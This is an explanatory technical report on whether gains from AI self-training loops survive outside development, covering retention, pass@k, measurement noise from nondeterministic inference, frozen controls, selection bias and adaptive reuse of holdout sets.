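# Whether AI self-training gains measured before release hold up in deployment

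## Self-training loops and what it means for a gain to transfer

Self-training means training an AI system on material it produced itself in order to improve it. A language model writes many answers to a set of questions, a check selects the answers worth keeping, and developers train the model further on those. They then repeat the process with the new model. Developers use this method because having people write worked solutions is slow and expensive. They usually report the result as a rise in score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Users later give the model different tasks and run it inside other software, so the improvement they see can be smaller than the reported one, or absent.

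Measuring how much smaller a gain is in deployment requires choosing carefully which quantity to subtract from which. This section describes the self-training loop first, because several of the ways a gain can be lost begin there.

### One round of the loop

In every round, the model samples outputs, a verifier checks them, the developer selects some based on the check, and an update changes the system. "Verifier" here means anything that judges outputs, such as an answer key, a program that runs tests, a vote, or the model itself.

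Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the simplest verifier, a list of known answers. Their model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and one of their datasets was CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They showed the model ten worked examples and had it write a rationale, a short chain of reasoning, followed by an answer, for each of the 9,741 training questions. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned the model on them, which means they trained it a little further on this small set. The fine-tuned model then wrote the rationales for the next round. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training examples too closely.

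In this form, the loop gets no training data from questions the model answers incorrectly. Zelikman and colleagues therefore put the right answer into the prompt for those questions and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. They kept the rationales that succeeded and removed the hint, as though the model had reached the answer unaided. The loop compares only the final answer with the key. With five choices, a random guess is right one time in five, and the rationale that precedes a lucky guess goes into the training data with the others.

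When there is no answer key, a model's agreement with itself can substitute for one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique of sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training method, sampling 32 chains per question from a 540-billion-parameter model. In its worked example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrées and tips 20 per cent. Two of three chains arrive at $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96. The method adds the two chains with the majority answer to the training set and discards the third.

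The vote happens to be right about the restaurant bill, but the winning answer is, in the paper's words, "not necessarily a correct answer". Huang and colleagues rely on a pattern they observed on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, where answers reached by more chains were correct more often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways for a vote to go wrong. The model's most frequent answer may be false, in which case more samples only make that answer more certain to win. Or the right answer may be the most frequent in the long run but lose in a small sample, in which case more samples help. A popular wrong answer does more damage when the training loop repeats. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards that answer, which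 increases its share of the vote from round to round.

Self-training loops also differ in how they update the model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 answers per question, gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 if it did not, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with fine-tuning on the most common answer, and noted that fine-tuning discards the other answers while reinforcement learning makes them less probable.

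A model can also judge its own work directly. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used one model both to solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth and to judge the solutions. They asked for each judgement several times and kept only the clear verdicts. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved 31.0 per cent of the puzzles at the start, 40.7 per cent after one round, 43.3 after two and 44.1 after three, using the best setting tried in each of the later rounds. A single round that used the true answers to check solutions reached 46.6 per cent. This method, called oracle supervision, is the yardstick for loops that lack the answers.

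A self-training loop need not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can instead rewrite a skill, which is a stored procedure, checklist or piece of code that an agent loads before a task, or the harness, which is the software around the model with its prompts, tools and memory. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a loop for skills. An agent attempts training tasks with the current skill, an editor reads the feedback and writes a revision, and the revision replaces the old skill if it passes a check. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a technical report on a digital-avatar agent called TaoLive, describes a loop in which the AI groups failures and proposes edits, and a developer decides whether to adopt them. Accuracy on the team's development set rose from 82.40 to 92.13 in the first round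 and to 92.55 in the second. The third and fourth rounds made at least one of the team's two measures worse, so the team kept the version from the second round.

### Scores and splits

Language models sample their answers with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over several, 16 per question in the main experiments of Zuo and colleagues. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

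pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct answer, and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49 per cent, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

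Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Codex, the programming model in that paper, solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one sample and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. But the higher figure depends on having a way to recognize a working program among the hundred, and the experiment used unit tests, which are small programs that check another program's output. Someone who uses the model for autocomplete has no such tests and gets one suggestion. For most products, pass@1 is therefore closer to what the user experiences, and a gain in pass@k reaches the user only if the product has some way to choose among samples. Majority-vote training can also raise pass@1 while leaving pass@k about the same, because it moves probability towards an answer that the model already gave most often.

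Machine learning developers have long divided tasks into three sets to avoid inflated scores. The system learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set, also known as the development set, to compare versions and decide when to stop. They don't use the test set until those decisions are final. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents whose harness evolves around a fixed model, split 97 banking tasks into 50 for training, 20 for validation and 27 for the test. Validation tasks are part of development even though nothing trains on them, because a developer who picks the best of twenty versions by validation score will tend to pick one that was lucky on those 20 tasks.

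### Development, held-out and deployment gains

The development gain is the score after the loop minus the score before it, on the tasks that developers used to train, tune or choose the system. The held-out gain is the same difference on tasks not used for any of these purposes. The deployment gain is the same difference on the tasks that real users bring to the released product. Retention is the held-out or deployment gain minus the development gain, in percentage points, so a negative value means that part of the gain disappeared. Piao and colleagues define retention this way for skills, using training and test tasks. This report extends their definition to deployment.

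The published headline figures below measure different kinds of gain, but none is a deployment gain. Zuo and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by training on the competition questions without their answers. That figure is fair for a system that may adapt to the questions it has to solve, but it is a development gain. The best-known result of Zelikman and colleagues, a rise from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent on the development set of CommonsenseQA, is very probably a development gain too, since they ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best results. Their rise from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent on the GSM8K test questions is closer to a held-out gain. So is Huang and colleagues' rise from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent on the same benchmark, because they trained on its training questions.

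An invented example shows the arithmetic. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Setting (invented figures) | Before | After | Gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50 | 62 | 12 | |
| Held-out | 48 | 56 | 8 | −4 |
| Deployment | 40 | 43 | 3 | −9 |

The "before" column matters as much as the "after". The new version scores 62 per cent in development and 43 per cent in deployment, but only nine of the 19 points between them are lost gain. The other ten reflect harder tasks, since the old version also scored lower in deployment, at 40 per cent against 50 in development. It would be a worse mistake to compare the new version's deployment score of 43 with the old version's development score of 50 and conclude that the update did harm. The old version therefore has to be tested again in each setting, on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the new one. This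 is inconvenient in deployment, because either the old version must keep running for some users or somebody has to reconstruct what it would have done.

The subtraction also assumes that both scores use the same scale. If the development score counts exactly correct answers and the deployment score counts satisfied customers, subtracting a three-point deployment gain from a twelve-point development gain gives a meaningless number. One can then say little more than whether each score rose. A ratio would not solve this problem, and it can also mislead when gains are small. For example, a development gain of one point followed by a held-out gain of three would appear as 300 per cent retention, even though both gains may be noise.

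### Where a gain gets lost

Some of the difference can arise before any user is involved. Scores vary from run to run, so an unlucky "before" or a lucky "after" looks like improvement. Running an untrained copy of the model, called a frozen control, through the same evaluations shows how much of this to expect. Selection adds to the noise, since a developer who tries many versions and reports the best one also reports some luck. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent produced 99 proposals for rewriting its own code, the process accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The same grade decided which rewrites were kept, so the paper does not present the increase as evidence of generalization beyond the selection benchmark, and it tests other benchmarks separately.

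Another possibility is narrow generalization, in which the system does improve, but only at something particular to the development tasks. How much of this a held-out set reveals depends on how different it is from those tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tests agents at five increasing distances: instances the agent has already met, new instances of the same difficulty, harder instances, other tasks in the same category, and tasks in another category. On new instances of the same difficulty, 16 of 18 pairings of method and task improved. Results were less consistent at greater distances. One method, for example, improved on new instances of a game but got worse on harder ones. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which used chess, Go and Hex, likewise found that gains on held-out games of a familiar kind often carried over only in part to stronger settings. Reports of a held-out gain should therefore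 state how far the test set is from the development tasks, because an eight-point gain on new questions from the same source means something different from an eight-point gain on harder questions from elsewhere.

The remaining losses arise in the move from the laboratory to the product. Users bring different tasks from those in the benchmark, describe them less completely, and change their minds halfway through. The product also runs different software from the laboratory's, with its own prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. A skill tuned to the laboratory's harness may refer to a tool that the product's harness lacks.

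A single retention figure is not enough to separate these causes. In the invented example, the drop from 8 points to 3 might come entirely from the users' tasks or entirely from the software. Evaluators can find out by changing one thing at a time, for instance by running the held-out tasks in the product's own harness. If the gain is still 8 points there, the software does not reduce it, at least on those tasks.

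### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the new version gains its 12 points by making five attempts at every task and submitting the one it rates best. By the definition this is a gain, and users receive it if the product also makes five attempts. But the self-training loop may not deserve the credit, because the old version might do as well with five attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, averaging results over three models. With one attempt, the starting harness solved 68.2 per cent of the tasks. When the model made five attempts with the same harness and chose among its own solutions, it solved 72.3 per cent. When a comparable budget was used to evolve the harness instead, the result was 67.4 per cent. Neither method had access to the tasks' unit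 tests. In long games, however, harness evolution was well ahead at matched budgets, so the objection does not rule out such methods in general.

The definition still holds in this case if the "before" and "after" measurements use the same budget per task. On the GSM8K test questions, Huang and colleagues' untrained model scored 56.5 per cent with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4 with voting, while the trained model scored 82.1 with voting. Training therefore added 7.7 points. Subtracting 56.5 from 82.1 would give 25.6 points and wrongly credit the training loop with the gain from voting. Extra cost can still be worthwhile, and buyers can judge this for themselves if the cost is reported with the gain. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues found that eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. Yet one of those eight solved more of the banking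 tasks at least once in four attempts than the original agent did in eight, and for less money in total.

An average gain can also hide losses on individual tasks. A 12-point gain on 100 tasks can come from 12 newly solved tasks and no new failures, or from 30 newly solved tasks and 18 new failures. A customer who relies on one of those 18 tasks would get worse results. In *Beneath the Surface*, each of the sixteen evolved agents gained some tasks that the original had never solved in eight attempts and lost some that it had solved at least once. One agent's average success on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, although it lost ten tasks while gaining thirteen. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-driven scientific research, some agents did worse on 12 of 20 test tasks but still had a positive overall gain because their improvements on the others were larger.

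Some of this turnover is chance. An agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail all of its next eight attempts about a third of the time, even if it has not changed. Retention doesn't capture the real turnover, because it is zero whenever the held-out average rises as much as the development average, regardless of what the update broke. It therefore has to be reported with a count of regressions, which are tasks that the old version handled and the new one does not. How heavily to weigh regressions depends on how much they matter to users. Piao and colleagues, in their method for improving skills, count one breakage as heavily as two repairs, reasoning that a skill that breaks working tasks serves a user worse than one that changes nothing. The factor of two is a choice, but giving breakages more weight seems right to most people who have been through a software update.

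The last case is a gain on tasks that users rarely bring. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the development tasks are spreadsheets, on which the loop adds 20 points, and half are letters, on which it adds 4. The development gain is 12 points. If only one user task in ten is a spreadsheet, the deployment gain is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4, or 5.6 points, even though the improvement on each kind of task carried over intact. Retention is −6.4, which is accurate about what users receive but misleading as evidence of a fault in the training. Reweighting the development results by task type would have predicted the 5.6 before release. But the current mix of tasks may change. Users may bring few spreadsheets because the old version handled them badly, and bring more once they notice the improvement, in which case a deployment gain measured in the first week understates what the update is worth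 to them.

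## Apparent gains produced by measurement noise

Part of a gain measured during development may be random variation in scores between runs. A later, more careful measurement will then be lower, and the drop will falsely look like a failure of the improvement to transfer.

Xu and colleagues tried to measure how large this part is. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 256 mathematics problems each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one version the verifier was an answer key, as in STaR, and in another it was a majority vote over eight of the model's own answers. Another version trained Qwen on solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation and is not self-training, but it served here as a positive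 control. It should produce a real improvement, so a measurement that missed it would be suspect.

The team sampled 128 answers to each test problem before training and after every round. They ran the same evaluations on the untrained Qwen3-8B, which they kept frozen as a control.

### Losses and gains without any training

The corruption-to-learning ratio divides the number of problems that a model loses by the number that it gains:

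CLR = (problems solved before and unsolved after) / (problems unsolved before and solved after)

A ratio above 1 means that training broke more problems than it fixed. The count depends on how "solved" is defined, and a problem is often judged by a single answer at temperature zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). One would expect this method, called greedy decoding, to give the same answer every time.

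Xu and colleagues ran the frozen model twice in this way on 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Nine problems went from solved to unsolved and six went the other way, a ratio of 1.5. If they had trained the model between the two runs, they could have attributed this difference to the training. The 128 sampled answers show that the solved and unsolved labels were unreliable. One of the nine problems counted as losses was a number theory problem that the model solved 90 per cent of the time in both runs. One of the six counted as gains was an algebra problem on which its success rate fell from 13 to 2 per cent.

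Greedy answers vary because of how servers do arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000, whereas 4 + 4 + 1000 rounds to 1010. Servers process requests in batches, and the software chooses an order of additions that is fast for the current batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

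Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a model received 1,000 identical requests, at temperature zero, for text about the physicist Richard Feynman and produced 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42. Using a fixed random seed is no substitute because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the sampling of tokens and not the underlying arithmetic.

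Xu and colleagues tested whether batching explained their own result. Between two runs, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests were in progress at once, compared with four when requests were sent one at a time. Batching therefore accounts for most of the changes but perhaps not all, and a customer of a hosted service can't control what other customers send. Hardware adds to the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which measures the spread of greedy accuracy over 12 runtime configurations, notes that evaluators often can't control which hardware they use.

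A single greedy answer would be an unreliable measure even with perfectly reproducible software. Training alters the weights, and even a useless alteration can change the last digits of the token scores, which can change the choice between nearly tied tokens. The trained model would therefore still show spurious gains and losses, but the frozen control would no longer help detect them because its answers would never change.

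A better measure is the share of the 128 sampled answers that are correct. Xu and colleagues count a problem as newly solved when this share reaches 59 per cent and as newly unsolved when it falls below 41 per cent. A problem keeps its previous status if its share is between these thresholds. Each threshold is about 9 percentage points from one half, which is twice the largest possible standard error, 2 × √(1/(4 × 128)). The frozen model lost one of the 200 problems and gained none under this rule.

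### The expansion rate

A model can gain accuracy by solving more reliably the problems it already solved occasionally. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, proposed the expansion rate to measure gains on problems that were previously out of reach. It is the share of problems that the trained model solves at least once in k attempts and the original model never does. They set k to 1,024 and tested on problems that the original models had failed every time. Four models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 5 and 21 per cent, and two that had learned from a stronger model's solutions scored 59 and 66 per cent.

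Xu and colleagues restate the measure with an explicit threshold m:

ER(m) = (problems with no correct answer before and at least m after) / (problems with no correct answer before)

With m = 1 this is the original rule. They applied it to the frozen, untrained model on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, using 128 attempts per problem in each run. The model never solved 25 of the problems on the first run, but it solved seven of those 25 on the second, for an expansion rate of 0.280. One of the seven asks for a probability involving the divisors of 2025. The model usually divides by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but in one of its 128 attempts on the second run it happened to divide by the correct number.

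This happens often because choosing problems that scored zero includes many that the model can solve but happened to miss. A problem that the model solves once in 128 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in a first run of 128 attempts. If it does, it still has a 63 per cent chance of being solved at least once in a second run. The figure of 0.280 can't be subtracted from the *MATH-Beyond* results, which come from different problems and eight times as many attempts. But the same selection effect applies there, so the lower results are hard to interpret until somebody runs the untrained models again.

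Requiring at least two correct answers brings the frozen model's rate to zero on that pair of runs, because each of its seven "expansions" consisted of exactly one. But the problem in the example above still has a 26 per cent chance of two or more correct answers, so false expansions could still occur without appearing in a single pair of runs. Xu and colleagues could check more pairs because each of their training runs began with an evaluation of the same untrained model. Those eleven evaluations make 110 ordered pairs.

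| Correct answers required (m) | Frozen, one pair | Frozen, all 110 pairs | Majority vote | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.364 |

The majority-vote model in this comparison had trained on the AIME problems themselves, yet its rate at m = 2 is still slightly below the frozen model's. Compared with the single pair of evaluations, its rate would have looked like a small real expansion. Measuring the noise once, or even a few times, is not enough. With four of the eleven evaluations, the estimate for m = 2 could fall anywhere between 0.022 and 0.098, depending on which four were used. It took nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 0.02 of the final value.

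Xu and colleagues conclude that no threshold repairs the statistic, which slightly overstates their results. At a threshold of m = 5, the noise is nearly gone and distillation still scores 0.364. They do show that nobody could have known in advance that five was the right threshold. It works for these 60 problems at 128 attempts, and a threshold that strict would miss a modest improvement.

### A test for each problem

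Their replacement drops the threshold. They pool the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 baseline answers per problem, and compare the trained model's 128 answers with that pool using Fisher's exact test. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If training made no difference, the two correct answers were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The chance that both fell among the trained model's 128 is (128 × 127)/(1,536 × 1,535), or about 0.7 per cent. With only one correct answer, the chance would be about 8 per cent, which is weak evidence that training helped.

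The large pool makes the test sensitive. Against a single baseline with 128 failures, the trained model would need seven correct answers to give comparable evidence. Testing sixty problems also creates sixty chances of a false alarm, so the team tightened the cutoff with a standard procedure that limits the expected share of detections that are false to 5 per cent.

Pooling assumes that the eleven evaluations differ only by chance, but according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical nondeterminism may affect results above temperature zero as well. Xu and colleagues found that the evaluations varied about as much as independent random draws would. They also held out each evaluation in turn and tested it as though it came from a trained model, and none of the eleven produced a detection.

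### Token caps, small samples and single runs

Evaluators usually limit the length of an answer. On a set of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time, the limit was 2,048 tokens, and answers cut off at the limit counted as wrong. Distillation taught Qwen its teacher's long-winded style, and after one round the share of answers cut off rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. By the end, distillation appeared to have broken 177 problems, more than any other method, for a ratio of 1.10. Among finished answers, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 84.5 per cent, though this probably overstates the improvement because short answers tend to go with easy problems. A longer limit might recover many of the 177 problems, so it would be a mistake to read them as lost mathematical ability, although users of a product with the same limit would still see the loss.

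Counting gains and losses also takes far more problems than measuring accuracy, because only problems near the boundary between solved and unsolved can cross it. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 crossings, but telling the two self-training methods apart would have taken about 249 for each, so the team built the larger set. A test of the model's refusals had a similar problem with sample size. With ten harmful requests, training appeared to reduce refusals by 10 points. With fifty, three repetitions on the same majority-vote model gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall is statistically significant, and a team that had run the test only once might have published it as a safety finding. But the data don't rule out a real fall of several points.

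Training is partly random. A number called the seed fixes the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. Xu and colleagues ran two methods with three seeds each and scored them on the same 175 problems. The method using the answer key had corruption-to-learning ratios of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. The method using the majority vote had ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so it was beneficial once and harmful twice on the same data. The usual error bars, computed by resampling the problems, would not have revealed this variation. For the first majority-vote run on the full set, they gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which excludes both other results.

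Reinforcement learning on the majority vote was even less stable. On the harder training problems, used for the AIME tests, all three runs, each with a different seed, ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, one of them after a single round. In another run, a developer who watched only the training signal would have seen an improvement just before the end, as the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent. Over the same period, the share of test answers that were cut off rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

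### What survives the controls

For the final comparison on AIME, the team trained every method on the same stream of problems, none from the tests, and kept similar amounts of text for the fine-tuned versions. They selected 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The table shows how many problems had a detected improvement, with results for separate seeds listed in order.

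| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Of 22 rarely solved | Of the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Answer key, fine-tuning | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
| Frozen control | | 0 | 0 |

Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, and self-training on 0 to 2. The true gap is probably larger, because more than a third of the distilled model's answers still reached the 8,192-token limit. Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for each method's overall gain. Distillation still raised the odds of success on rarely solved problems nearly seven times as much as training with the answer key did, so a larger overall gain alone does not explain its advantage on these problems.

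Self-training produced real gains, mostly on problems that the model already solved sometimes, as theories of "sharpening" predict. On one problem about sharing marbles, the untrained model added three numbers correctly in 24 of 128 attempts. After training with the answer key, it did so in all 128, an improvement that a user who asks once would notice.

Training also caused real losses. On the 1,163 borderline problems, training with the answer key raised accuracy from 55.0 to 60.6 per cent but broke 106 problems that the model had solved before. Majority-vote fine-tuning broke 88. When the frozen model was evaluated the same number of times, typically only eight problems appeared to break. In both cases, more than half of the losses were larger than any change in success rate that the frozen model showed in twenty comparisons. On one of these problems, the untrained model converted 199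 to binary and counted the ones correctly in 104 of 128 attempts. After majority-vote training, it did so in only eight. It usually wrote the right digits, 11000111, but counted six ones instead of five.

These counts are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet such a loss. The team chose the borderline problems because their answers can easily switch between right and wrong. On the 200 MATH-500 problems, the two self-training methods lost one and two problems, and the frozen model lost one. On AIME, a model trained on votes that were wrong about 70 per cent of the time lost none, because there were only eight problems it could have lost. A test set can be too easy or too hard to show damage, so a report of "no regressions" needs to state how many problems were at risk.

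It is still unclear whether self-training can help a model solve problems it never solved before. Only ten AIME problems had no correct answer in all 1,408 baseline attempts. Distillation improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). The paper also states that self-training never achieved more than one correct answer in 128 on these problems, which contradicts the two self-training detections in its results, since a detection requires at least two correct answers.

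The experiment was small. All the training results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and from mathematics, with about 270 small update steps. The training problems were much easier than AIME, so a loop that learns only from problems it already solves had little chance of reaching the hardest ones. Longer training, or a loop that writes its own harder problems, might do better. The case for a frozen control depends less on these details because it rests on a model that did not train at all. The control is also cheap. The whole study cost $3,171, including $340 for the dedicated noise measurements, and many of the corrections only required re-examining evaluations the team had already run.

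## Gains inflated by choosing and training on the test

A frozen control measures how much an unchanged model's score varies by chance. But developers also keep the best-scoring of several versions and use each round's results to decide what to change in the next. Both practices inflate the development gain, even if each score is measured properly. A score can also be too high because the model's training data contained the test problems.

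### The best of twenty

Suppose a self-training loop has produced twenty versions of an agent, each of which would solve 60 per cent of all tasks of some kind. The developer scores every version on the same 200 tasks. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the true 60, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 66.5 per cent on average, 6.5 points above its true rate.

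This assumes the twenty scores vary independently. Versions from one loop share a model and tend to fail the same tasks, so suppose their scores correlate at 0.7. Then 70 per cent of the variance is luck that all twenty share, such as an easy batch of tasks, and it doesn't affect which version wins. The remaining variance has a standard deviation of √0.3 × 3.5, or 1.9 points, so the winner's advantage shrinks to 1.87 × 1.9, or about 3.5 points. If the old version also solves 60 per cent of tasks and shares the common luck, the developer will report a gain of about 3.5 points even though the loop improved nothing.

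| Versions compared | 200 tasks, independent | 200 tasks, correlation 0.7 | 2,000 tasks, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Each entry is the average number of points by which the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy. This bias grows slowly as more versions are tried and shrinks quickly as tasks are added.

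On 200 fresh tasks, the winner's expected score is 60 again. It won because its strengths happened to suit the old tasks, which doesn't predict its score on new ones. Retention is then about −3.5 points, although no ability was lost. Running the winner again on the old tasks is a weaker check because it removes only the luck of a single run. A version that is good with dates will score well again if those 200 tasks happen to contain many dates.

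Choosing the best-scoring version still makes sense when the versions really differ. If their true accuracies vary as much as the independent part of the noise in their scores, then on average half of the top version's measured lead is real. But it is a mistake to report the score used to choose that version as the size of the improvement.

### When each score shapes the next change

In the example, all twenty versions existed before the developer scored any of them. In a real self-training loop, the third version depends on how the second one scored. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate the measured gain much more than picking the best of a fixed set of versions does.

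Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a competition whose hidden answers are a list of zeros and ones. Using only the scores, the attacker submits random lists, keeps those that get at least half the answers right, and combines them by majority vote at each position. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the combined list would get about 57 per cent right, while the best single list would get only about 52. On answers that did not count towards the scores, the combined list is still right half the time.

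Few developers would do this on purpose. But a developer who keeps every small change that raises the validation score and drops every change that lowers it is doing something similar.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same effect with what looks like good practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which are set aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin flip, so no classifier could truly beat 50 per cent. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation held up in the holdout set, and built a classifier from the strongest 500. It scored over 63 per cent on both sets. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose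 attributes, which in effect made it training data. A typical surviving attribute would by itself predict only about 50.6 per cent of the holdout labels, but combining 500 of them was enough to produce that score.

### Two ways to ration the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout. The developer never sees the holdout set and submits each version to the program, which does the following:

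1. It computes the version's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold (four points in their experiment), to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

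The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from research on data privacy. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though its answers could be off by up to four points. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of versions that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit. But the theorem's constants are so large that even modest demands (100 versions, a budget of ten, answers within five points, 95 per cent confidence) require about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, and they do not intend the proof's values for direct use. In self-training, almost every query would also use up some of the budget,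 because a model usually scores higher on the tasks it trained on than on others.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and keeps only a record of the best score so far. When a new version beats the record by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old record. The variant that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two versions, about 2.7 points for the 200 tasks above with correlated scores. If the record is 60 and the next versions score 61.5, 62 and 64, the developer sees 60, 60 and 64, so she can't build on the half-point difference between 61.5 and 62.

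With a suitable margin, the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the gain from the majority-vote attack grows with the square root of that number. When Blum and Hardt applied the tuning-free variant to 1,785 submissions from a machine learning competition on Kaggle, the rankings hardly changed. But a margin of one standard error is lenient, because an equally good version clears it by luck about 15 per cent of the time. *The Ladder* also assumes plenty of test data and one record per developer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A laboratory that runs ten searches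 in parallel, each with its own record, would need about ten times as many test tasks.

### Little harm in practice

If reusing test sets inflated scores as much as theory allows, the effect should be large after a decade of research on the same few image collections. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

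Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because their new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. Overfitting to the old test images could also cause a drop, but it should have hurt the later models most, since researchers had more chances to fit those models to the old images. The later models actually lost the least. The best model was 26.4 points ahead of AlexNet, an early neural network, on the original ImageNet images and 28.2 points ahead on the new ones. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

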